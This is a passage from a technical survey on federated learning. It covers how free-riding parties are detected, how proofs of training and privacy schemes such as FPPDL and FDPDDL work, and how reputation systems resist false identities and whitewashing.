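| Test | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, very uneven | CIFAR-100, even | CIFAR-100, very uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on canaries | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
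| Cosine with canaries | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Consistency of labels | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Diversity of labels | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Size of update | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

With one free-rider among eight parties, flagging every party in every round would give an F1 score of 0.22. On very uneven CIFAR-10 data, the consistency test scored 0.11, below this baseline, and the canary tests were not much better. The 0.11 may be a fluke, as the consistency test scored 0.73 with two free-riders. Only the diversity test beat the baseline on very uneven data from both datasets.

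The diversity test works when honest parties have lopsided data, because they then look nothing like a blend. But in a group of specialist hospitals, an honest general hospital whose patients match the average could be wrongly flagged, because it would fit the blend as well as a free-rider does. The specialists could also be flagged, because the published z-score counts both unusually high and unusually low values.

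Three of the tests flag any party whose score is more than one standard deviation from the group's average. Unless all the scores are equal, at least one party is nearly always that far from the average, so these tests would flag someone almost every round even if everyone had trained. The cosine test avoids this because it evaluates each party separately. In a group of 100 with evenly distributed data, its F1 score was between 0.90 and 0.97 with 10, 20 or 40 free-riders, while the score of the extended autoencoder detector from 2019 fell to 0.05 or less with 40.

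The canary tests check only whether a party trained on the server's examples, which a party with no data of its own can do. Recasens and colleagues tried a free-rider that trained only on these examples. It passed the cosine test, though its loss still differed from that of honest parties. The researchers consider the label tests immune to this trick. Adding noise to updates for privacy also defeats the canary tests almost completely.

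### When parties hold different facts about the same people

In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different facts about the same people, whereas every party so far has had the same kind of records about different people. For example, a lender might know whether people repaid their loans, a shop might know what they bought, and a phone company might know where they travelled. The party with the labels, here the lender, is called the active party. The other parties turn their facts into lists of numbers called embeddings and send these to the active party for the joint prediction.

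A free-rider can send worthless embeddings and collect a reward. Comparing parties' embeddings doesn't work well as a check, because even honest parties, such as a shop and a phone company, produce different embeddings. In *PVF-FD*, Liu, Hua and colleagues (2025) present what they call the first detector for this setting. It gives the parties a second training task, in which they learn to capture information they share with the active party. It then measures the distance between each party's embeddings and the active party's using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that compares two whole distributions. Honest parties should end up closer than free-riders. The calculations run on encrypted embeddings.

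This distance depends on more than whether a party trained. If the phone company's records have little in common with the lender's, its embeddings may stay far away even if it trained honestly, yet unrelated information can be what improves a prediction.

### Proving the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof of training directly verifies that a party trained, whereas the tests above all infer this from the traces training leaves. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), such a proof shows that a trainer produced a model with a publicly known algorithm, and it can keep the data private.

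The trainer first publishes a commitment to its data and starting model, a short fingerprint that prevents it from changing them later. It then writes the training calculation as a long list of equations and convinces a verifier that it knows numbers satisfying all of them, without revealing the numbers. The verifier doesn't have to repeat the calculation. For example, a method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of about a million (2²⁰) terms to 20 short rounds of random challenges, which a false claim almost certainly fails.

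In joint training, a party would prove that its update is the output of the agreed algorithm, run on the current global model and the data it committed to. A replayed update can't meet this condition, however closely it resembles a real one.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies such proofs to large language models fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of added parameters. Each proof verifies one training step, including the model's output, the gradients and the parameter update. The system works on models with up to 13 billion parameters.

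Proving a training step takes far longer than performing it. In a review of computing requirements, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that zkLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the upper figure, a round of 100 steps would take about 25 seconds to train and nearly seven hours to prove. The largest model also needed a GPU with 80 GB of memory. A later system took 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four such GPUs.

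These proofs can cover models with 13 billion parameters because nearly all the parameters stay fixed. Proving takes much longer relative to model size when training changes the whole network. In a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the largest earlier system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds per step to prove training on an image network of 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, a hospital that trained on 600 images in batches of ten, with five passes, would take 300 steps and need about three days to prove a single round. The other parties would need only 0.13 seconds to check each proof. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is hard to prove because it is long and involves randomness, and because each step depends on the last.

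zkLLMPoT itself avoids this cost by proving something else. The trainer commits to a finished model, an auditor picks test texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model predicts them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main operations take 131 seconds to prove, however long the training was. But this is evidence of usefulness, and a free-rider could pass by submitting the joint model that it had just received. The proof can instead show an improvement over an earlier model, which would rule out returning the model unchanged but not a replay that happens to help.

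Spot checks are another way to save work. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), the trainer records every step, and the protocol sets a probability of checking. Spot checks work well against free-riding because a party that never trained has to fake every step. If a verifier checks each step with a 5% probability and always recognises a fake, a party that fakes 100 steps has a 0.6% chance of escaping detection. Xia and colleagues also list secure hardware that certifies what it ran, which is fast but requires trust in the manufacturer.

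### A valid proof of worthless training

Suppose a party with no patients generates 600 images of random noise, labels them at random and commits to them. It then runs the agreed algorithm on them and proves every step. The proof is valid because the party did what it claims, but the update is useless. The detectors that look for traces would probably pass it too, since the training was real.

A commitment shows only that the data haven't changed since the party committed to them. Showing that the scans came from patients requires evidence from outside the calculation, such as a digital signature from the scanner or an inspection of the hospital's records.

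A trainer can still prove narrower facts about its data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which a trainer first proves that a model came from its committed data. Auditors can then ask for the result of any calculation on those data, with a proof that it is correct. An auditor could ask for the number of distinct scans, which would expose the clinic that copied each of its ten scans 60 times.

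### Hard cases for both kinds of evidence

The table below shows how the two kinds of evidence should handle the difficult parties from earlier sections. Only the replay has been tested directly, in every column except the last. The other entries are inferred from how the methods work.

| Case | Contribution score | Traces of training | Proof of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten real scans, trained on honestly | Low, sometimes negative | Should pass, but the update may be erratic | Passes |
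| The only data on a rare disease | Often too low | May look like an outlier | Passes |
| The same records as another hospital | Zero under leave-one-out, shared credit under Shapley | Should pass | Passes |
| Ten scans copied 60 times | High by record count, low by entropy | Should pass | Passes unless it also counts distinct scans |
| A replay of last round's update | Often high | S2-WEF usually catches it | Fails |

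The hospital with the rare disease gains the least from the trace detectors. Chen's team found that uneven data narrowed the gap between honest parties and free-riders, and suspected that a few honest parties with extreme data were the cause. Most of these methods compare parties with one another, so they partly share the contribution scores' bias against unusual data. A proof avoids this bias because it doesn't involve the other parties.

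### Using both

Evidence of work can determine who is eligible for a reward, and a contribution score can then determine its size. In the earlier Shapley example, hospitals A and B had identical data worth 30 points, and C's replay took 6.7 of them. If a detector catches C, the evaluator should recalculate the values without C, which gives A and B 15 each. Only cancelling C's share would leave them with 11.7 each. The clinic with ten scans would stay in the group and receive a small reward.

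Because the detectors make mistakes, a single flag shouldn't be enough to expel a party. A group could instead act only when it has flagged a party in at least three of five rounds. With S2-WEF's false-alarm rate of 8.8%, an honest party would be flagged that often about 0.6% of the time, if the errors were independent. A free-rider that the detector catches in 95% of rounds would almost certainly be flagged at least three times. But a party that cheats in only two of the five rounds would usually get fewer than three flags. The errors also won't be independent for a hospital whose unusual data cause the same false alarm every round.

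A flagged party could appeal by proving some of its training steps, an option that RFFL lacks. If every party committed to its data and intermediate models in each round, the group could pick five steps at random and ask the accused party to prove them. At zkLoRA's upper figure, this would take about 21 minutes instead of seven hours. The commitments have to come before the accusation, or a free-rider could train only when challenged.

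*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that needs fewer resources and keeps both kinds of evidence in one record. For each training step, it records the documents used, a fingerprint of the resulting model and the model's results on a validation set. An auditor can detect later changes to the record, but the ledger doesn't prove that the listed documents produced the model.

A party can provide both kinds of evidence and still hold back most of its data. A hospital with 6,000 scans might train honestly on 600 ordinary ones, prove every training step and earn a fair score for a useful update that doesn't reveal the other 5,400.

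## What privacy protection hides from the raters

A rater has to read an update to judge it, but an update carries traces of the training records used to compute it, and an attacker who reads it may be able to reconstruct some of them. Designers of joint training therefore try to stop anyone from reading individual updates, which *DisAgg* (2026) calls a central requirement for practical systems. The usual method is secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the total of all the updates.

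FPPDL and FDPDDL are the two founding schemes that work without a server. FPPDL hides individual updates and so does not rate them, while FDPDDL leaves them readable but adds noise.

### A cipher that reveals only the sum

In FPPDL, a sender hides each value by adding a secret key to it. Sums wrap around at a fixed number, the modulus, like hours on a clock, and the parties' keys add up to zero.

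Suppose the modulus is 100 and parties A, B and C have the keys 30, 25 and 45. These add up to 100, which counts as 0. B wants to send A the value 5, and C wants to send A the value 7.

- B sends 5 + 25 = 30.
- C sends 7 + 45 = 52.
- A adds the two messages to get 82, then adds its own key to get 112, which wraps around to 12.

The keys cancel out, leaving A with 5 + 7 = 12. A can't decode B's message on its own, because 30 could stand for any value. If B's key were 20, 30 would stand for 10. The parties do this for every value in an update, after converting decimals to whole numbers. The real modulus is large enough that the sum of the updates never wraps around.

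The parties need new keys each round. If B reused 25 in the next round and sent 34, A would know that B's value had risen by 4. The keys come from either a trusted dealer or a joint cryptographic protocol run by the parties. A dealer fits badly with a scheme whose parties trust nobody, since it could reveal B's key to A, who could then subtract 25 from B's message. The parties also need new keys whenever they remove someone, because without C's message, A's calculation gives 30 + 30 = 60, which is meaningless.

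Each sender puts its messages in storage that anyone can access, so it adds two outer layers of encryption. It encrypts the message again with a fresh key, then encrypts that key with the recipient's public key. Public-key encryption is slow, so the sender uses it only on the short key instead of the whole update. Only the recipient can remove the outer layers, and even then it learns only the sum.

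### Five and seven, or twelve and nothing

If B had sent 12 and C had sent 0, A would also have ended up with 12. A therefore can't tell whether C contributed anything, and can't remove C's update to see whether the model gets worse. This is why FPPDL rates only the labels, and *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models* acknowledges that a party can label well and then send worthless updates.

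The payments have the same weakness. A buyer can't count the zeros in any one update, so a seller could collect 10,000 points for an update made up entirely of zeros.

A buyer can complain about a seller, who must then reveal its update, and a buyer who complains falsely pays a fine. But the buyer sees only the sum of the sellers' updates, so it doesn't know whom to accuse. If one of three sellers is cheating, a random accusation will be wrong two times out of three, and each wrong accusation forces an honest seller to expose its update.

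The protection also depends on the size of the group. With only two parties, the sum is the other party's update. With three, A can work out C's update if B tells A what it sent. A larger group hides each party's update better but also makes a single empty update harder to notice.

### Readable updates with noise

The FPPDL paper mentions an alternative in which parties add noise to their updates so that others can safely check them, but it warns that strong privacy may greatly reduce accuracy. FDPDDL takes this approach. During training, each party clips the gradient from each example, which limits its length, and adds random noise before updating the parameters.

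Lyu and colleagues give each party a privacy budget, ε, of 4 for making artificial samples and 2 for training, for a total of 6. This is a loose guarantee, since one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e⁶, or about 403, apart from the small allowance δ. For training alone, the factor is up to about 7.

The privacy guarantee may be even weaker than this. Before training, the parties expand their data a hundredfold by slightly altering images or repeating text records, and the privacy calculation appears to count each copy as a separate record. If so, the worst-case ε for a patient with 100 copies could be up to 100 times higher.

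Even so, there is a lot of noise. The published formula sets its size, relative to the clipping limit, at:

σ = √(2 × ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the budget for a single step and is at most 1. With δ at 10⁻⁵, σ is at least 4.8. A party with 600 images expands them to 60,000 and processes about 245 at a time, so after averaging, the noise on each parameter is about 4.8/245, or 0.02 of the limit. The average gradient can't be longer than the limit, so if it is spread evenly over 100,000 parameters, each one gets at most about 0.003 of the limit. The noise on a typical parameter is at least six times as large as the signal in a single step. Training still works because the signal builds up over many steps while much of the noise cancels out.

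This noise makes small contributions hard for a rater to detect. Suppose a modest honest update raises accuracy by 1 point on average, an empty update leaves it unchanged, and noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 points to each measurement. If the errors are normally distributed, a rater using a threshold of half a point will classify a party correctly about 60% of the time after one round. Averaging 16 independent rounds raises this to 84%, but a free-rider would receive updates throughout those rounds.

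Privacy noise obscures the contributions of small parties the most. A clinic with 60 images would process only about 77 examples at a time, so its updates would contain about three times as much noise. Small honest parties already resemble free-riders more than other honest parties do, and the extra noise makes them the hardest to distinguish from free-riders.

Averaging over more rounds doesn't help if the noise makes the model worse. A clinic whose noise lowers accuracy more than its data raise it will score below 0.5 in FDPDDL's leave-one-out test, while an update of all zeros scores exactly 0.5. Raters can easily spot all zeros, because honest updates always contain noise. But a free-rider has no records to protect, so it can add just enough noise to look plausible and do less damage to the model than the clinic does.

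Each party must also stop training once it has used up its privacy budget, because any further training on its data would break the privacy guarantee. From then on, it looks like a party that trained honestly for a while and then chose to stop. The noise also undermines checks of whether a party has trained, such as FRIDA's canary tests.

The accuracy figures suggest how much the noise reduces accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, with four parties and a simple network, the best party reached 73.74% under FPPDL, 67.74% under FDPDDL and 57.85% when training alone. With 50 parties, the gap between the schemes shrank to 2 points (86.51% and 84.51%). The schemes also rate parties differently, so noise may not explain the whole gap.

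### Artificial samples for the first test

A hospital can't send its competitors real scans for the labelling test that opens both schemes, and a suitable public dataset may not exist. Each party therefore sends samples from its generator, which is trained to produce output that a second network can't tell from real records. Only the second network has access to the real data, so adding noise to its training also protects everything the generator makes. The party can then produce as many samples as it likes without using up more of its privacy budget.

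The FPPDL paper lists a rough estimate of other parties' data distributions as one of the two purposes of sharing samples, although both papers say that the samples reveal neither real records nor the true distribution of the data. Differential privacy limits what the samples reveal about any one record, but not what they reveal about the dataset as a whole. If a third of a hospital's samples show the same disease, its competitors learn what it specialises in. Banks might consider similar information about their customers a trade secret.

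A disease with only a few records may hardly appear in the samples, because the noise hides small contributions. The labelling test then can't show which other parties recognise it.

Free-riders can use the samples too. In FPPDL's experiments, each party made 1,000 samples. A party with 600 images and a sharing level of 0.1 would release 60 of its samples at random each round, and nearly all of them over 100 rounds. In a group of 50, a free-rider could collect almost 49,000 unlabelled images, far more than the 600 an honest party started with. Lyu and colleagues note that a party with very little data could use such samples to learn general features of the images, then train a classifier on its own few labels. They argue that this doesn't endanger the others' privacy, but it would help the party pass the labelling test.

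### Inferring quality from changing groups

A server that receives only sums can still learn about individual parties if it selects different ones each round. Suppose A and B together improve the model by 5 points, A and F by 3, and B and F by 2. If each party always adds the same amount, A must add 3 points, B 2 and F nothing.

Real improvements vary at random and shrink as training goes on, so Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, replaced the equations with three rules. When a round improves the model more than the round before, everyone in the better round gains a point and everyone in the earlier one loses a point. When a round makes the model worse, everyone in it loses a point. In this example, F is a free-rider:

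| Round | Parties | Change in accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | +4 | None |
| 2 | A, F | +1 | −1 each, because round 3 did better |
| 3 | B, C | +3 | +1 each |
| 4 | C, F | −0.5 | −1 each |

B ends with 1 point, C with 0, A with −1 and F with −2. F comes last, as it should, but A also loses a point because it shared a round with F.

The method needs no extra cryptography and only one accuracy test per round. The team tried it on free-riders that sent zeros, using evenly distributed data and 100 rounds of training. These are the average final scores:

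| Parties (selected per round) | Free-riders | MNIST, simple network: honest / free-rider | CIFAR-10, convolutional network: honest / free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2) | 1 | −3.6 / −13.0 | −4.5 / −25.0 |
| 25 (5) | 1 | −5.3 / −8.1 | −7.8 / −14.3 |
| 25 (5) | 2 | −1.5 / −1.2 | −2.8 / −7.3 |
| 100 (10) | 1 | −8.3 / −12.6 | −10.2 / −9.4 |
| 100 (10) | 5 | −8.4 / −8.5 | −9.7 / −15.0 |

The free-rider stood out clearly among five parties. In larger groups, free-riders and honest parties often had similar scores, and twice the free-riders scored better. With 100 parties, each took part in only about ten rounds, always alongside nine others, so there was little evidence about any one party. When the team ranked parties by the quality of their labels, leave-one-out did better than the three rules, especially in larger groups, but it requires each party's individual update.

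When every organisation takes part in every round, as is usual, the rules give them all the same score. Pejó and colleagues recommend full participation as a defence, because they regard the method mainly as a privacy leak. Any method that lets the server find a free-rider also lets it find out which hospital has poor data.

### Scores from four models

When everyone takes part in every round, each party can still test four models: the old model, the new one, the new one without its own update, and the old one with only its own update. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) built two scores from these models in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, the same two that beat leave-one-out at finding a party with switched labels.

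The first score, Fair-Private, averages what a party adds when it joins last and what it adds when it joins first. The server then rescales the scores so that they add up to the value of the final model. In the earlier example, hospitals A and B have identical data worth 30 points and C has nothing. A and B each add 0 when they join last and 30 when they join first, so each gets 15. C gets 0. These scores are exactly the Shapley values.

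In tests on four image datasets with nine parties, Fair-Private's rank correlation with the true Shapley values was between 0.83 and 0.98, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for leave-one-out. With nine parties, a round of Fair-Private takes 20 model tests, while testing every possible group takes 512.

But only A can subtract A's update, so A has to calculate its own score and can lie about it. C could claim to have added 15 points, and each party would then get 10.

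The second score, Everybody-Else, removes this temptation by leaving a party's own report out of its score. B and C can each measure how well the group does without them. Both groups include A, so the average of such reports gives some information about A. The rank correlations were about as high as for Fair-Private.

A party that adds nothing still gets a good score. In an example from the paper, three parties add 0, 1 and 2 to any group, and their scores are 0.75, 1 and 1.25. The differences shrink further in larger groups. If nine honest parties each add 1 and a tenth adds nothing, the formula gives each honest party 0.90 and the free-rider 0.89. The free-rider ranks last, but a threshold of two-thirds of the average would never remove it, and a small measurement error could hide the difference.

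Jaramillo Velez and colleagues consider this a minor drawback compared with the benefit of preventing parties from inflating their own scores, since a free-rider can send noise instead of an update that adds nothing. They also assume that everyone trains honestly and lies only about the scores, so their results don't show how well either score detects free-riders. A party can still lower the others' scores by under-reporting. The team suggests using the median report to limit this, but assumes that there is no collusion and that no one uses false identities. Every party also needs the same representative test set.

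### Testing encrypted models

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer. A server can therefore combine and test models it can't read. Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa (2022) used this in *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* to calculate Shapley values round by round while also protecting the test data, which each party supplies from its own records.

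The first version, HESV, uses one server and encrypts both the models and the test data. Multiplying two encrypted numbers is very slow, so the second version, SecSV, encrypts only the models and splits each test value into two random-looking shares. With a modulus of 100, for example, 7 could become 61 and 46, which add up to 107, or 7 modulo 100. Each of two servers gets one share, and neither can recover the 7 unless they collude.

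SecSV also skips many of the tests by assuming that if two models both classify an image correctly, their average will too. The team proved this for simple linear models and found it almost always true for the neural networks they tried.

Overall, they report that SecSV was 7.2 to 36.6 times as fast as HESV. The gain was smaller in their detailed timings for sorting news articles. HESV took 4,400 seconds, 28 times as long as the same scoring without encryption, and SecSV took 1,054 seconds, 6.8 times as long. The errors in the Shapley values were small, at about 0.003 for HESV and 0.001 for SecSV.

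SecSV still has to test every possible group of parties, and Zheng and colleagues add that sampling groups saves little when there are only a few parties. The scores also reveal something about each party's data. Because the scores are ordinary Shapley values, a free-rider that replays last round's update would get as much credit as it does without encryption.

### Hiding the sender instead

A rater can also read an update without knowing who created it. In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2021), each party encrypts its update for the server and hands it to another party, which randomly either submits it or passes it on, so the server can't tell which party it originally came from.

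If the server finds the update bad, blame passes back along the chain. Each party avoids punishment by showing a signed message from the party before it. The first one that can't do so loses reputation. The other parties store the reputations, so the server doesn't learn whom they punished.

This takes little computation because the server works on unencrypted updates. For a model with 900,000 parameters, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues put the encryption time at about 0.29 seconds, compared with 3,111 seconds for a common form of homomorphic encryption. FPPDL's cipher also avoids most of that time, since it only adds keys. An update goes through two other parties on average if each party has an even chance of passing it on. In a simulation with 100 parties that differed in how often they sent good updates, the correlation between that frequency and their final reputation was 0.977.

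These reputations are reliable only if the server's test for bad updates is. The team's test flags updates unusually far from the centre of the batch, so a replayed update would probably pass, while one from the hospital with the rare disease might not. That hospital may also lose its anonymity, because the server can guess who sent an update that teaches the model to recognise a disease only one hospital treats.

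## Keeping score without a trusted server

The scheme by Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues hides who sent an update, but a server still determines which updates are good. In joint training, a server usually combines the updates, tests them on a validation set, keeps the scores and removes low scorers. Without a server, the parties have to divide these jobs among themselves.

In FDPDDL, each party combines the update values it buys, tests them on its own validation set and keeps its own scores. The only joint decision is whether to remove a party, which a shared ledger does after a majority vote. The ledger also handles payment, because the parties don't trust one another to deliver or to pay.

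### An exchange on the ledger

When the group starts, the ledger's first block records a public key for each party, which the others use to check its signatures. Suppose hospital A then wants 9,000 update values from hospital B. Lyu and colleagues describe the exchange roughly like this:

1. A writes an order on the ledger. It contains the number of values, the tokens A will pay and a public key for encryption.
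2. B encrypts its 9,000 largest values with a fresh key, then encrypts that key with A's public key. It puts both in storage that anyone can read.
3. B records a hash of the encrypted values on the ledger, with a pointer to A's order. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
4. Once B's record is on the ledger, 9,000 tokens move automatically from A to B.
5. A decrypts the key, uses it to decrypt the values, and adds them to its model.

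If A denies that B delivered, B can reveal the values to everyone. The other parties then use the fresh key that B used, which they also need, to encrypt the values again and compare the result with the hash. If the hashes match, a special transaction on the ledger punishes A. If B cheated, B faces the same kind of punishment.

Settling a dispute therefore makes the update public. This is less serious in FDPDDL than in FPPDL, because B added noise before sending anything and the privacy guarantee holds however many people read the result. But the other parties also get the 9,000 values for free, although A had to pay for them.

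The published protocol seems to have a gap, because the hash covers only the encrypted values. B could encrypt good values correctly, then encrypt the key to those values with the wrong public key. A couldn't decrypt the message, but the values B revealed in a dispute would match the hash, and the group would punish A. Including the encrypted key in the hash would probably fix this.

A more basic limit is that the ledger can prove only what B sent. If B sends 9,000 zeros or a replay of an old update, the hash is still valid, and B receives the tokens before A opens the message. A can then only lower B's score and buy less next time. The ledger prevents B from later changing the record, but A still has to judge the update using its own data.

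The ledger also reveals the private scores. Lyu's team specify that only party A knows its credibility list, but A orders values in proportion to credibility, and the ledger records its orders. If A orders 5,000 values from B, 3,000 from C and 2,000 from D, anyone can work out that A's scores for them are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, unless a seller's limit reduced one of the orders. D can then retaliate by lowering its own score for A.

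Users of the auction site eBay were apparently reluctant to give negative feedback because they feared getting it in return. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) mentions that eBay's founder urged them to give negative feedback when a trade deserved it.

### Seven hospitals and eight accounts

Lyu's team recognise that malicious parties could collude to push out an honest one or raise each other's scores. They argue that FDPDDL can always detect such collusion as long as most participants are honest, but they report no experiment testing this. The majority rule counts accounts, so it also depends on how many one actor can open.

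Suppose seven honest hospitals train with one actor who controls eight accounts. Removing an account takes reports from a majority, which is eight of the 15 accounts. The actor can therefore remove all seven hospitals one by one, while the hospitals can't remove any of the false accounts because they have only seven reports.

The actor doesn't even need all eight votes. If the eight accounts label every image in the opening test as a 7, then 7 is always the "right" answer. With ten equally common digits, honest hospitals match it about 10% of the time and the false accounts always do. An honest rater then divides the credibility as follows:

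- each of the six other hospitals gets 0.1 / (6 × 0.1 + 8 × 1), or about 0.012
- each false account gets 1 / 8.6, or about 0.116

FDPDDL's threshold for 15 parties is 0.044, so each hospital's own software reports the other six hospitals. Each hospital then has six reports against it from honest parties, and two more from the actor are enough to remove it. RFFL, which used a server to keep the scores, also removed its honest parties when saboteurs outnumbered them.

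A minority of false accounts can also get an honest member removed. With four false accounts, the group has 11 members and removal takes six reports. If two honest hospitals find the rare-disease hospital useless and report it, the actor can supply the other four reports. Removing a false account takes reports from six of the seven honest hospitals, so the account stays if two of them are too unsure to report it.

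The ledger may need more honest members than the vote does. *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models* points out that a permissioned ledger requires a protocol by which the members agree on its contents even if some of them are faulty or dishonest. Standard protocols for this work only if more than two-thirds of the members are honest. With seven honest hospitals, the ledger's guarantee therefore holds against three false accounts but not four.

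FDPDDL can run on a permissioned ledger or an open one such as Ethereum. On an open ledger, new accounts cost very little. The labelling test is the main obstacle to opening several, but an actor with one decent model can use it to pass the test for each account.

### Crowding a private list

FDPDDL's later test is harder to manipulate because each rater measures accuracy on its own validation set. False accounts can rate one another highly without changing a rater's measurements, but they can still take up space on the rater's list.

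Suppose a hospital has six honest partners whose updates help a little, and it rates each of them 0.52. It rates a seventh account, which sends empty updates, 0.50. After rescaling, the seventh account gets 14% of the credibility. If its owner runs eight such accounts instead of one, together they get 56%. The hospital then tries to spend more than half its tokens on empty updates, even though it rated every account correctly.

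### Why a symmetric score can't resist false identities

A reputation function turns the ratings that accounts give one another into scores. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, so that renaming the accounts does not change their scores. A simple vote and an average of everyone's ratings are both symmetric.

Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation function can resist false identities, apart from trivial ones such as one that gives everyone the same score. Traupman cites this result as a reason to look for ways to detect false accounts. Cheng and Friedman also found some asymmetric functions that resist false identities, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues note in a paper on stronger forms of resistance.

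The argument against symmetric functions uses copied accounts. Suppose A and B are respected hospitals, and both give a low rating to C, a free-rider. C invents two accounts, A′ and B′, and makes them rate each other and C exactly as A and B do. C rates A′ and B′ exactly as it rates A and B.

The pattern of ratings now has two identical halves, with C in the middle. Swapping A with A′ and B with B′ leaves the pattern unchanged, so a symmetric function has to give A′ the same score as A. C now owns an account with as good a reputation as the best hospital's, without having helped anyone.

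An asymmetric function can avoid this by starting from an account that the attacker doesn't control, such as that of the party that wants to know whom to trust. For example, A could rate a stranger by multiplying the ratings along the best chain of recommendations. If A gives B 0.9 and B gives C 0.5, then C's score is 0.45. C can invent 100 accounts that all give each other a perfect 1, but every chain from A to these accounts has to pass through C, so none of them can score more than 0.45 or raise C's own score.

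C now has 101 accounts with a score of 0.45. If the group gives each account a share of the model, a vote or a payment, C still profits from the extra accounts. A function that stops false identities from raising a score is therefore not enough when the reward depends on the number of accounts.

FDPDDL uses both asymmetric and symmetric rules. The private scores from the second stage are asymmetric because each party relies on its own tests. The removal vote and the opening test's majority label are symmetric, and the actor with eight accounts wins by attacking them.

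### EigenTrust with a false friend

EigenTrust, the 2003 method for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to ratings from well-trusted users. At every step, Kamvar and colleagues also send a fixed share of all trust, a, to a few pre-trusted users:

new trust in i = (1 − a) × Σⱼ (trust in j × j's rating of i) + a × pᵢ

Here pᵢ is user i's share of the advance trust, which is zero for ordinary users. The calculation repeats until the values settle. In a simulated network of 1,000 users, this took fewer than ten repetitions.

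Suppose A is the only pre-trusted user and a is 0.2. A gives 90% of its trust to B and 10% to C, and B gives all of its trust to A. C has rated nobody, so under EigenTrust's rules its trust goes to A. C then creates a false account, and the two give all their trust to each other. The formula gives these results:

| | A | B | C | False account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C has one account | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.04 | – |
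| C adds a false account | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Adding one false account more than doubles C's score. Without the pre-trusted user, A would lose a tenth of its trust to C at each step, none would come back, and C's two accounts would eventually hold all the trust. With a at 0.2, they hold 0.19 between them, and adding more false accounts wouldn't increase this total.

EigenTrust is asymmetric because it treats the pre-trusted users differently, but this example shows that asymmetry alone doesn't make a function resistant. Kamvar's team report that EigenTrust greatly reduced bad downloads in simulations, even when up to 70% of users formed a malicious group. They call the pre-trusted users essential and warn that none may belong to such a group. They suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. Rival banks would have to agree on who should have this role, which is much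 the same problem as agreeing on a server.

Seuken and Parkes showed in 2011 that reputation mechanisms with three particular properties can't prevent "strongly beneficial" attacks, in which false identities bring gains far out of proportion to the effort involved. Stannat's team later proved that this result no longer holds under stricter definitions of an attacker's benefit, and proposed a minimal set of requirements for resisting such attacks. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) proposes a system with a proven guarantee under very pessimistic assumptions.

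In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) describe an inherent trade-off between making a reputation system generalisable, doing without trusted parties and resisting false identities. They aim to tolerate false identities by limiting what an attacker can gain from them, which is probably a more realistic goal for an open network than keeping them out.

### Coming back under a new name

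*Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) discusses three threats from strategic users. They may use false identities to create praise, give careless or dishonest feedback, or shed a bad reputation by leaving and returning under a new name, which is known as whitewashing.

Friedman and Resnick analysed whitewashing as a game in 2001. Players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. In every round, some players leave for good and the same number of new ones arrive.

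If players can't change their names, the others can punish anyone who defected in the previous round. Everyone then has a reason to cooperate, provided that each player has at least a 50% chance of staying for another round. If players can change names freely, a player can defect, take a new name and defect again, earning 2 points per round while a player who cooperates earns 1.

In theory, a community can restore cooperation if everyone stops cooperating forever as soon as anybody defects, but then a single malicious player or typing mistake would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick prove that when such players or mistakes are possible, no stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation than one that makes newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment at first.

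For example, established players could defect against newcomers, who must still cooperate. A player who defects and changes its name gains 1 extra point now, but in the next round it loses 1 point instead of earning 1. This 2-point difference means that changing names brings no expected gain if the chance of staying another round is at least one half. Honest newcomers receive the same treatment, which Friedman and Resnick consider an unavoidable social loss when names are easy to replace.

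Joint training could require newcomers to supply useful updates for several rounds before receiving any. FDPDDL instead gives a party its full stock of tokens as soon as it passes the opening test. If a removed free-rider can register a new key, it can label the samples with the model it kept and probably score as well as an honest hospital. Its return also restarts the opening stage for everybody.

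A free-rider new to the group would struggle to meet its dues because it has no earlier models from which to build a replay. Dues would work less well against an actor with two accounts, who could use the models one account receives to build replays for the other.

Another option is to charge newcomers an entry fee, after which they can be trusted from the start. Unlike treating newcomers badly, a fee wastes nothing, because someone else receives the money. But it keeps out anyone who expects to gain less than the fee costs. A small rural hospital might be unable to pay the fee or to contribute for several rounds without reward.

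Friedman and Resnick propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An issuer checks each person's identity and gives them exactly one pseudonym per community, using encryption so that the pseudonym doesn't reveal who they are. Members can stay anonymous, but they can't get rid of a bad record by taking a new pseudonym.

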